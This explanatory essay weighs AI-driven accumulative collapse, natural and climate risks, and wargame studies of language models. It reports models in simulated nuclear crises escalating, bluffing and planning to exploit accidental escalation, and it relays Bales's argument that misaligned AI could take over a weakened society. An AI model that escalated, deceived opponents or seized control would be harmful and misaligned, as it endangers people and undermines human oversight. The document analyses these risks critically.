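By 2040, AI runs much of daily life, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Propaganda tailored to each person has made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted the surveillance methods of authoritarian states, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs.

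An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at the same time. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets collapse and riots break out. After years of fake news and deepfakes, people distrust one another too much to restore order. AI systems that used to make only minor errors in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail in unfamiliar conditions. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

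The scenario clearly shows how one harm could aggravate another. It is less convincing as an example of a small shock bringing down a weakened society, because losing power on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. A better test would compare a society that survived a modest attack with one that did not survive the same attack. Kasirzadeh describes recovery as extremely challenging and irreversible collapse as a real possibility, but does not explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding.

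### Three meanings of "no single trigger"

Saying that a catastrophe needs no single trigger could mean that no event is enough by itself, that many different events could set it off, or that there is no identifiable event at all. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true even if the next is false.

A peanut can kill someone with a severe allergy, but it is harmless to most people, and most other foods would not harm the person with the allergy. By contrast, influenza, a fall or a heat wave could each kill someone who is old and very frail. A man can also go bald over 20 years without the loss of any particular hair making him bald.

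Kasirzadeh's own definition includes a triggering event, but she claims that the event would do limited damage if earlier disruptions had not weakened society. Arnscheidt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from research on past collapses, in which a particular hazard may start the process but weaknesses inside the society determine how it ends.

Christiano most clearly supports the claim that many events could be the trigger, since several kinds of shock could start the breakdown he described. Kasirzadeh's definition also leaves the trigger unspecified. Bales mentions in passing that a society weakened by AI could be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war.

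The idea that a catastrophe can happen without an identifiable triggering event appears mainly in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, though Bales also allows for it. He writes that interacting harms could "cause or constitute" a catastrophe. If they constitute one, nothing further has to happen. For example, power might gradually concentrate until a few states or companies permanently controlled the world.

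| Claim | Who holds it | Does it fit Ord's "single decisive event"? |
|---|---|---|
| No event is enough by itself | Kasirzadeh; Arnscheidt and colleagues | Yes; the collapse can be the decisive event |
| Many different events could be the trigger | Christiano; Kasirzadeh, by leaving the trigger open | Yes, for the same reason |
| There is no identifiable event | Kulveit and colleagues; Bales, for some outcomes | Only if a decisive moment can pass unnoticed |

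Ord may have a reply to the last claim. He counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, and such a dystopia could form slowly. There might still be a moment after which escape was impossible, even if nobody could identify it then or later. Ord and Kulveit could then agree about what happened, though a moment that nobody can identify is of little use to people trying to prevent the catastrophe.

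### A model of falling resilience

A simple model shows how much slow damage could matter. Suppose that shocks of all kinds, such as wars, pandemics, blackouts and financial crises, arrive at random, once a year on average. Their sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so small shocks are common and large ones rare. Society collapses if a shock exceeds its resilience, *R*, the largest shock it can recover from. The chance that a given shock exceeds *R* is e^(−*R*), so the risk of collapse in any one year is about e^(−*R*).

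If *R* stays at 7, the yearly risk is about 0.09%, and the chance of a collapse within 21 years is about 2%. Now suppose that *R* is 7 in the first year and falls by 0.2 each year, reaching 3 in the last. Adding up the yearly risks gives:

1 − exp[−(e^(−7) + e^(−6.8) + … + e^(−3))] = 1 − exp(−0.27) ≈ 24%

| Resilience over the 21 years | Average time between shocks large enough to cause collapse | Chance of collapse |
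|---|---|---|
| Stays at 7 | About 1,100 years | 2% |
| Stays at 5 | About 150 years | 13% |
| Stays at 3 | About 20 years | 65% |
| Falls steadily from 7 to 3 | From about 1,100 years to about 20 | 24% |

The slow decline makes a collapse about 12 times as likely, even though the shocks are no larger or more frequent than before. About 60% of the collapses in the declining society happen in the last five years. There would be little to see for most of the period, so someone who judged the danger by the number of collapses so far could easily conclude that the warnings were wrong.

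### Who or what to blame

In more than 90% of cases where the declining society collapses, it could have survived the final shock, perhaps a cyberattack, at its original resilience. The shock still matters, because without it the society would not have collapsed that day.

Preventing the final shock would also delay collapse by much less in the weakened society. At a resilience of 3, another shock large enough to cause a collapse would arrive in about 20 years on average, compared with about 1,100 years at a resilience of 7. Similarly, stopping Princip in 1914 might only have delayed war in Europe until the next crisis.

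The final shock can still matter morally and practically. Someone who deliberately attacks a power grid is responsible for the attack, however fragile the country was. Even the stronger society would have collapsed under a shock greater than 7. Twenty extra years could also be enough time to repair the damage.

Whether the final shock is itself the existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Greaves considers a rule that counts only the harm that is part of an event itself, as drownings are part of a tsunami. Under this rule, a cyberattack that killed few people directly would be the cause of a catastrophe but not the catastrophe itself. Greaves objects that most of the loss from any existential catastrophe lies in the long future that follows, so even a permanent dictatorship's seizure of power might not qualify.

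Under the definition Greaves prefers, which is based on the expected value of the future, the catastrophe would instead be the decline, even though no single year of it was catastrophic. If resilience had fallen to 3 and nobody could restore it, a collapse would be likely within a few decades. If that collapse would be permanent, much of the expected value of the future would be lost before the final shock arrived.

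### Which assumptions carry the result

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on some of the assumptions, especially that very large shocks are extremely rare. With an exponential distribution, a society that loses a tenth of its resilience, from 7 to 6.3, doubles its yearly risk of collapse. If the chance of a shock larger than *x* is instead 1 ÷ (1 + *x*)², the average shock is still 1, but very large shocks are much more common. The chance of a collapse within 21 years is then about 28% if resilience stays at 7, and about 49% if it falls to 3. The decline still adds to the danger but no longer accounts for most of it. The case for concentrating on the shocks themselves gets stronger as shocks that no society could survive become more common.

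The model also assumes that nobody repairs the damage. If resilience fell from 7 to 5 over ten years and people then restored it at the same speed, the chance of a collapse over the whole period would be about 6%. That is three times the risk in the stable society, but a quarter of the risk in a society whose resilience keeps falling.

In the basic model, resilience falls for reasons unrelated to the shocks. In the accumulative hypothesis, earlier disruptions weaken society. The model can include this by having each shock permanently reduce resilience by a fifth of the shock's size. With one shock a year of average size 1, resilience would again fall by about 0.2 a year. But resilience might rise instead if people learned from each shock, as airlines and regulators often do after a crash.

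The model also simplifies by treating resilience as a single number. A country might have excellent hospitals and an electricity network that fails in every storm. Arnscheidt and colleagues use a similar picture, in which the world is a ball resting in a valley and a hazard can push it over a hill into a worse valley. They warn that this picture is vastly oversimplified, since there are many possible disasters and many routes to them. The model leaves out what happens after a collapse, so it can show that slow damage makes a collapse more likely, but not that the collapse would be permanent.

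### How slow damage could worsen a nuclear crisis or an accident

The accumulative hypothesis is compatible with fears of nuclear war or an AI accident, because either could be the final shock. In the model, a shock of size 3 or more arrives about once every 20 years. Suppose each of these is a nuclear crisis, and resilience is the most severe crisis that leaders can get through without launching. If resilience is 7, about 2% of the crises end in war. At 5 the figure is about 14%, and at 4 it is about 37%. Past peaceful outcomes would therefore be poor evidence of safety if leaders had since become worse at handling crises.

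Automation bias, fear of losing hidden submarines and fake videos would not start a war in calm times, but each could make a false alarm like the one in 1983 more dangerous by leaving leaders less able to handle it. Leaders who had seen many convincing fake videos might disbelieve a genuine message from the other side. Better sensors could make a false alarm less dangerous.

An accident would be more dangerous if people had forgotten how to manage without the system that failed. A hospital whose staff can still work on paper could get through several days without its computers. If it had dismissed those staff, the same outage could kill patients within hours. The benefits office in the earlier example would have a similar problem if its AI began paying the wrong people.

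Bales extends the argument to a takeover by misaligned AI. Such a system could be less capable and still take over a society that had already handed most decisions to AI, and a society distracted by other crises would be slower to notice the takeover. Concentrated power may also be easier to capture. Some historians use this to explain why the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America, where power was more widely spread. So people who doubt that AI could defeat a healthy society might still worry that it could defeat a damaged one.

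### Past collapses and the problem of complexity

Kasirzadeh replies to two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed many times without humanity dying out or losing its future. She answers that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, so a collapse in one region could quickly spread to the rest. She cites COVID-19, which began in one place and disrupted economies and supply chains almost everywhere.

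This answers only half of the objection, because connections help explain why a collapse might be global but not why it would be permanent. COVID-19 is an awkward example, since trade and travel recovered within a few years, partly thanks to vaccines that scientists in several countries developed and shared. A stronger reply would show that survivors could not rebuild, perhaps because they had lost the skills and tools for simpler ways of life. Without that, the hypothesis is a better argument for a global catastrophe than for an existential one. Kasirzadeh seems to allow for this, since she also mentions a weaker version about catastrophic risk.

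The other objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as an advantage, because it makes the hypothesis more realistic than a story about paperclips. She wants researchers to build computer simulations, monitor how harms combine and look for early signs that society is approaching a dangerous threshold.

This description may be realistic without being useful, because if almost any bad news counts as a sign of weakening, the hypothesis will seem confirmed whatever happens. Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds lie, and she accepts that researchers do not yet know how to measure the combined risk or how the feedbacks interact. Arnscheidt and colleagues think it is impossible to know the full state of the global system, and they note that early warning signals for tipping points have often been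 better at explaining past changes than at predicting new ones.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to use the hypothesis to forecast a collapse. It also casts doubt on Kasirzadeh's conclusion that there is no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That conclusion may be true, but mostly because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of either.

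The hypothesis is more useful for deciding how to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who fears only a sudden takeover would concentrate on the few companies that build the most advanced AI. Kasirzadeh supports central oversight of those companies, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons, but she also wants a network of regulators to watch different parts of society and share what they find. Financial regulators similarly look for risks that could spread from one bank to another. She argues that people who study discrimination or disinformation now rarely work with those who study extinction, so nobody is responsible for harms that grow from one into the other.

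People can also strengthen a society without knowing what will threaten it. Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend keeping backups of vital infrastructure, dividing large networks into parts that can work separately, and preserving several ways of responding to a disruption. Companies and governments tend to neglect these measures because they cost money and make systems less efficient in ordinary times. In the model, raising resilience from 3 to 4 would cut the yearly risk of collapse by almost two-thirds, whether the next shock was a cyberattack, a war or a pandemic.

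## The view that nature is the greater danger

People who say that nature threatens humanity more than AI does may mean natural hazards, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics, or they may mean that humans are damaging the environment badly enough to bring civilisation down. Humanity's long survival is good evidence that natural hazards are unlikely to cause extinction soon, but it is almost no evidence about climate change, because no earlier humans changed the climate this fast.

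### The survival argument

Nobody can list every natural hazard, let alone estimate the chance that each would kill everyone. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) avoid this problem in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* by treating all natural hazards together. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of natural extinction had been high throughout that time, our ancestors would probably not have survived so long.

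If the risk of extinction were the same every year, *m*, the chance of surviving one year would be 1 − *m*. The chance of surviving 200,000 years in a row would be (1 − *m*)^200,000, which for small *m* is very nearly e^(−200,000*m*). Our species would have had about an 82% chance of lasting until now at a yearly risk of 1 in a million, and practically no chance at 1 in 1,000.

To turn this into an upper bound, one chooses how lucky our ancestors could reasonably have been and solves for *m*. If the chance of the record was 1 in 10:

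*m* = ln(10) ÷ 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000 a year

If it was 1 in a million:

*m* = ln(1,000,000) ÷ 200,000 ≈ 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year

If the yearly risk were above 1 in 14,000, our survival so far would therefore have had less than a one-in-a-million chance. The bound of 1 in 87,000 is much less secure, because it is based on a one-in-ten chance of survival, and events that unlikely happen often. Neither calculation gives the probability that the true risk is above the bound. To calculate that, we would also need to estimate how likely each level of risk seemed before considering the record.

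The bound falls as the record gets longer. Fossils from Morocco may extend the history of our species to 315,000 years, which would lower the bound from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 137,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers it to 1 in 870,000, but that treats earlier human species as part of our own record even though most of them died out.

A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 adds up to about 0.7% over a century, and 1 in 87,000 to about 0.1%. Someone who thinks natural hazards are more likely than AI to cause extinction this century must therefore put the risk from AI below 0.7%, and probably below 0.1%.

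### Could our ancestors just have been lucky?

Humanity's long survival might make the risk of extinction look lower than it is, because only a species that has survived can study its past. This is called an observer selection effect. A survey of people who had survived Russian roulette would make the game look safe for the same reason.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their bounds. They assumed that early humans had to take some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could date fossils and estimate risks. If that step could happen by chance at any time, the distortion is small. For example, if species typically died out after 1,000 years but typically needed a million years to develop science, almost all of them would die out first. The few that succeeded would have developed science unusually fast, after about 1,000 years on average,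 so their scientists would find a short record. A record of 200,000 years would therefore still be evidence of low risk. In this model, the bounds rise only to about 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 53,000, however long the step typically takes.

The argument fails if developing science takes a fixed time, say 200,000 years. Every species that developed science would then have survived at least that long, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed time is implausible because it leaves no room for chance in how language and culture develop. They point out that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that the timing of cultural change varied, but it doesn't prove that anyone could have developed science 100,000 years earlier.

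The fossil record of other species provides a check, because their extinction would not have stopped humans from being here to study it. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000. The typical human or near-human species lasted roughly 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. All of these figures are well within the bounds.

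### Why survival does not rule out collapse

Our ancestors could have lost 90% of their population several times without dying out. The bounds therefore apply to extinction, but not to the collapse of a civilisation or the death of a large share of humanity.

The eruption of the Toba volcano in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago was the most severe of the past two million years. Researchers disagree about whether it caused a crash in the human population, but communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Estimates of how often volcanoes throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material range from once in 17,000 years to once in 1.1 million. The more frequent estimate implies a chance of about 0.6% per century. If every such eruption caused extinction, that frequency would exceed the bound on the extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, so most presumably do not.

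A similar eruption today could be much worse for civilisation than for the species. Small groups of hunter-gatherers could move and look for other food, but eight billion people now depend on regular harvests. Stored grain, long-distance trade and weather forecasts could help, so it is hard to say how many would die.

Asteroids are a weaker candidate. One at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about every 500,000 years, and some researchers think an impact of that size would fall short of a global catastrophe. One at least five kilometres wide hits about every six million years. Pandemics have been far deadlier in recent history. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the 14th century, and the 1918 influenza killed tens of millions. The case for ranking natural hazards above AI is therefore stronger for global catastrophe than for extinction.

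### Dangers our ancestors did not face

The bounds apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so humanity's survival before 1945 is no evidence about how dangerous they are. The same formula gives much weaker bounds for shorter records:

| Record | Length in years | Yearly risk that gives this record a 1 in 10 chance | Yearly risk that gives it a 1 in a million chance |
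|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* has not died out | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Farming has not collapsed worldwide | 12,000 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 870 |
| Nuclear weapons have not caused extinction | 81 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 6 |

AI agents have existed for only a few years, so humanity's survival so far cannot settle how dangerous they are. Even if they carried a 37% yearly risk of human extinction, humanity would have a 1 in 10 chance of lasting five years. This is not evidence that the risk is anywhere near 37%, but it does mean that estimates have to come from arguments about how a catastrophe would happen.

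Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a rough argument that human-made risks are greater than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on annual natural risk. They also list biotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) as possible future dangers. They admit that such comparisons are much more speculative than their bounds on natural risk.

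People can also make a natural hazard worse. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed in one region, and a government could mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack. The bounds are still some help in these cases. If natural disease now carried a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, so most of the danger would come from those conditions.

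### The case that climate change could cause a collapse

Kemp and colleagues argue in *Climate Endgame* that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. Changes in climate played a part in the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies, and in all five great mass extinctions. People are now adding carbon to the atmosphere faster than at any other time in the geological record. Large farming societies have existed only in the unusually stable climate of the last 12,000 years.

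Kemp and colleagues expect most of the deaths to come from famine, extreme weather, war and diseases carried by animals such as mosquitoes. The chance that the four main maize-producing regions lose more than 10% of their output in any one year is 7% with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C. If several exporters had poor harvests together and banned exports, countries that relied on them could face hunger, unrest and a financial crisis at the same time.

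Some of the places at greatest risk already have weak governments. About 30 million people now live where the average annual temperature is above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. In one scenario, about two billion people would live in such places by 2070. Heat and humidity could also become deadly in parts of South Asia, where India and Pakistan are nuclear-armed rivals. Kemp and colleagues think a worldwide failure would probably begin in one region and spread.

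They advise caution about the historical examples, because premodern societies could not ship grain across oceans when a local harvest failed.

### How hot could it get?

The figure of two billion people comes from combining the SSP3-7.0 emissions scenario with high population growth. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, consider that scenario implausible because it assumes no climate policy and a world still heavily dependent on coal in 2100. The high-end scenario they consider more plausible leads to 2.1–3.5°C of warming by 2100. In economic models, that much warming reduces world output by about 2–15%. Even under pessimistic assumptions about growth, income per person would more than double in most countries.

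Burgess and colleagues' criticism of the scenarios looks stronger now than it did in 2022. In April 2026, the scientists who design scenarios for the next round of climate modelling judged the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the highest old scenario, implausible. They cited cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. Pielke quotes their explanation in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (2026) and adds that their new set also drops SSP3-7.0. In the highest new scenario, fossil fuels emit 3,438 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100, less than half the 7,380 billion in SSP5-8.5, according to Pielke's *The Retreat Continues* (2026).

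*Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, argues that this was not a retreat, since modellers update their scenarios every round to reflect what has happened. That is a fair defence of the modellers, but the two billion figure still looks more like an extreme case than a forecast.

In their *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues concede that such high emissions are unlikely, but argue that lower emissions could still produce the same temperatures. The best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere eventually warms the Earth by 3°C, but they put the chance of more than 4.5°C at 18%. The Earth is on course for about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, according to Eos' *Earth's Climate May Go from Greenhouse to Hothouse*, so if the climate warms moderately more in response to carbon dioxide than expected, it would pass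 the 3°C that Kemp and colleagues call extreme.

### Tipping points

Warming could also reach tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a change continues by itself. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster.

Estimates of these thresholds have fallen. Tim Lenton, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter and one of Kemp's co-authors, told The Independent, for *End of the world as we know it*, that 20 years ago researchers thought tipping points would become as likely as not at 4–5°C of warming, and that they now think this is true at 1–2°C. An assessment by 160 researchers, published by Global Tipping Points (2025), concludes that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their threshold at 1.4°C, and that the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm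 water north, are at risk below 2°C.

A collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is one of the more plausible ways a climate tipping point could cause famine in many countries. It could disrupt the monsoons that farmers in Africa and Asia depend on, and temperatures in Edinburgh could fall as low as −30°C, according to The Independent's *World crosses first major climate tipping point with coral reef collapse*.

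One tipping point could also lead to another. Meltwater from ice sheets could weaken the AMOC, and a weaker AMOC could turn parts of the Amazon into savanna, which would absorb less carbon. Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*, warn that such feedbacks could commit the planet to long-term temperatures about 5°C above preindustrial levels. They identify 16 parts of the Earth system that could tip, 10 of which would add to the warming. Swinda Falkena, a climate scientist who was not involved in the paper, told *Eos* that this outcome is unlikely but plausible enough to worry about.

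Many of these changes would be irreversible but slow. In computer models, Thwaites, a glacier in West Antarctica, kept losing ice for at least 150 years after researchers switched off the ocean-driven melting beneath it. According to NDTV Profit's *The Doomsday Glacier Is Melting*, a separate study estimates that Thwaites could add up to about 3 centimetres to sea levels by 2100 even without further warming, roughly double earlier estimates. The whole West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough water to raise sea levels by about five metres, which would submerge many coastal cities, but the rise would take centuries and most people would have time to move. UA.News' *Scientists warn of risk of irreversible changes in frozen regions* gives a much faster worst case, a rise of 2.5 metres by 2100.

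Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the term "tipping point" oversimplifies very different climate processes and conveys urgency without helping people decide what to do. Permafrost, for instance, has no single threshold, because it thaws at different temperatures depending on the soil and the ice in it. Kopp and colleagues also think the term leads people to confuse political targets, such as 1.5°C, with physical limits.

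### From a hotter world to a catastrophe

A hotter world would not necessarily collapse. Kemp and colleagues divide the risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and people's reactions. They calculate that if each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe in at least one layer is about 5% (1 − 0.99^5).

The 99% is only an illustration, and the result assumes that failure in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. If all five layers had to fail independently, the same numbers would give a chance of 1 in 10 billion. Neither assumption is realistic. Strong warming is less dangerous if societies cope well, but it also makes coping harder. Nobody knows how much the layers affect one another, and the economic models behind the reassuring growth forecasts represent wars and simultaneous crop failures poorly.

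Burgess and colleagues also object that predictions of disaster can do harm. Fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. Kemp and colleagues answer that research on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, helped the cause of disarmament. Both examples concern how people use warnings and are not evidence about how likely climate collapse is.

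The evidence that climate change could contribute to a catastrophe is stronger than the evidence that it could cause one alone. Repeated crop failures could leave governments less able to handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis, a loss of resilience like the one in the accumulative hypothesis. Extinction from heat alone is far less plausible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a rough 2009 estimate of a 1% chance of 20°C of warming, which would make most of the planet uninhabitable. Even if each doubling of carbon dioxide caused 4.5°C of warming, reaching 20°C would take more than four doublings, and people have so far raised the concentration by about half.

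## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers test how AI systems behave in a nuclear crisis by putting them in simulated ones. Most of these tests use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Few specialists expect a government to let one order a launch. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he adds that these models already advise human strategists. A model that tends to escalate could affect a crisis through its advice, even if a person always makes the decision.

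### The first wargames

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran wargames in which language models made decisions for fictional countries. Most of the models escalated, and some got into arms races that in rare cases led to the use of nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

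In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues write more cautiously that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that they changed with the scenario. Their game offered no nuclear options, so it does not show whether the experts would have been slower to use nuclear weapons. The study is still valuable because people and models faced the same crisis, unlike in the three larger studies that followed in 2026.

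### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and more nuclear weapons, while State Beta had a much larger army.

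On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose the action it would actually take, so it could bluff. Both sides acted at the same time, and neither saw the other's announcement until the next turn. They chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

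Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the lowest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. Only the player that had the accident was told about it.

Each model had 14 plays, counting both sides of the game against itself. The table gives the share in which it reached each level.

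| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat to attack cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% (12 plays) | 64% (9) | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% (11) | 29% (4) | 7% (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% (9) | 36% (5) | 14% (2) |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the program's accident rule turned a less severe choice into all-out war. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen to give a final warning before attacking cities. In the other, it had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets.

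*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's totals mix accidents with deliberate choices. There were 46 accidents, in 18 of the 21 games. They may also have raised the figures for tactical use, because one accidental step turns a nuclear threat into a nuclear strike. Payne does not report how many strikes began that way.

The percentages also come from very few games. Claude started no all-out war in its 14 games, but a model that starts one in 19% of games would still have about a 5% chance of starting none in 14 (0.81^14). Claude's record is therefore weak evidence that it would never start one.

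### What the 95% figure means

Most news reports led with the claim that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne's paper first gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on alert, and later as the share in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Both can be right, since 20 games out of 21 is 95%. In the one game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling.

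King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* both used the second meaning. The press figure therefore matches the paper, but the count may be too high. Payne's "tactical use" covers every action at or above a first tactical strike on his ladder, and two of those actions are threats to attack cities. He notes that three such threats came before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The table would still count a player that only made threats as having used a nuclear weapon.

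Other accounts report these results differently. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75% of games. That is close to the share of individual plays with tactical use (32 of 42), so the outlet may have averaged the three models' rates. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, use one of the 95% figures for games in which at least one side made nuclear signals, but that happened in every game.

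The AI Frontiers commentary describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time, but that figure is a share of games, not decisions. Payne counts 28 actions at or above tactical nuclear use, excluding any on the last turn of a game. Even if both players had taken such an action on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 decisions, or about 11%.

The commentary also endorses a New York Post headline that called AI models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, but Payne's study had no human players. He instead compares the models with the historical record, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. No leader in that period has faced the rules of his game, and he notes that 80 years without nuclear use may partly be luck.

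### Did deadlines make the models more dangerous?

Nine of the games had no deadline other than a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Whoever held more territory at the deadline won, but most of these games ended sooner because one side gained a decisive lead. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in one of six plays and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use in all eight plays and won six of them.

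In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. Gemini concluded that it was bluffing and predicted a conventional attack. On the next turn, GPT-5.2 chose the tactical strikes that the accident rule turned into all-out war. In another game, one turn before the deadline, Claude similarly mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakening resolve.

If deadlines made no difference and the plays were independent, a split as lopsided as GPT-5.2's would occur in only about one in 330 tournaments, so chance is a poor explanation. But only GPT-5.2 showed this effect; Claude and Gemini acted about as forcefully with a deadline as without one.

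The deadline games also used different scenarios. In the first-strike scenario, each player's prompt included a warning that the enemy was about to launch, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, the enemy was trying to overthrow the player's government, and the prompt included the words "all options must be considered". All three all-out wars happened in these two scenarios. Two of them came on the fourth and fifth turns of games that could have lasted 15, so an approaching deadline can hardly explain them.

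Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. He mentions earlier runs of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back despite the same warnings. This suggests that deadlines matter, but he gives no numbers for those runs. A better test would run every scenario many times, with and without a deadline, and change nothing else.

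### Why no model made a concession

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they may predict that any concession would ruin their reputation.

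The game's design is a simpler explanation. A player that backed down lost territory to an opponent that did not, and got nothing in return, because the rules gave the two sides no way to reach a settlement. In 1962, President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey, but Payne's models could not make that kind of bargain. Several prompts also warned that a player that backed down would lose its allies or invite new challenges.

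These incentives may not be the whole explanation. The models did not see the scores attached to the actions, and a player that was comfortably ahead could have made a symbolic gesture without losing its lead. But the game never rewarded compromise, so the results cannot show that the models are incapable of it.

Threats rarely worked either. After a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the opponent reduced its own level of force only 25% of the time. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but once it reached the nuclear level, it acted more aggressively than it had announced more than half the time. Its opponents had a record of this and still failed to adjust.

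The models' handling of accidents is more worrying. The prompts suggested that a model might want to tell its opponent about an accident, but no model explained that an escalation had been unintended. Some planned to exploit the confusion, and opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression. Inadvertent escalation could turn into war this way. The incentives excuse this behavior less, because a model would not have lost territory by explaining.

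Payne's paper is a preprint that contradicts itself in places. In several footnotes, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but in the main text he attributes both cases to accidents. He also gives two rates, 18% and 14%, for how often an opponent de-escalated after tactical nuclear use. These errors don't change the main findings, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between the models.

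### Asking for advice 380,000 times

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI asked eight models for recommendations instead of having them play against each other. They used 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In 76 of these, a crisis might escalate, and the model had to recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. The researchers put different countries into the same scenario, shuffled the order of the options and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

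Jensen and colleagues found that every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Models recommended threatening to use them much more often. The share of answers that recommended either threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

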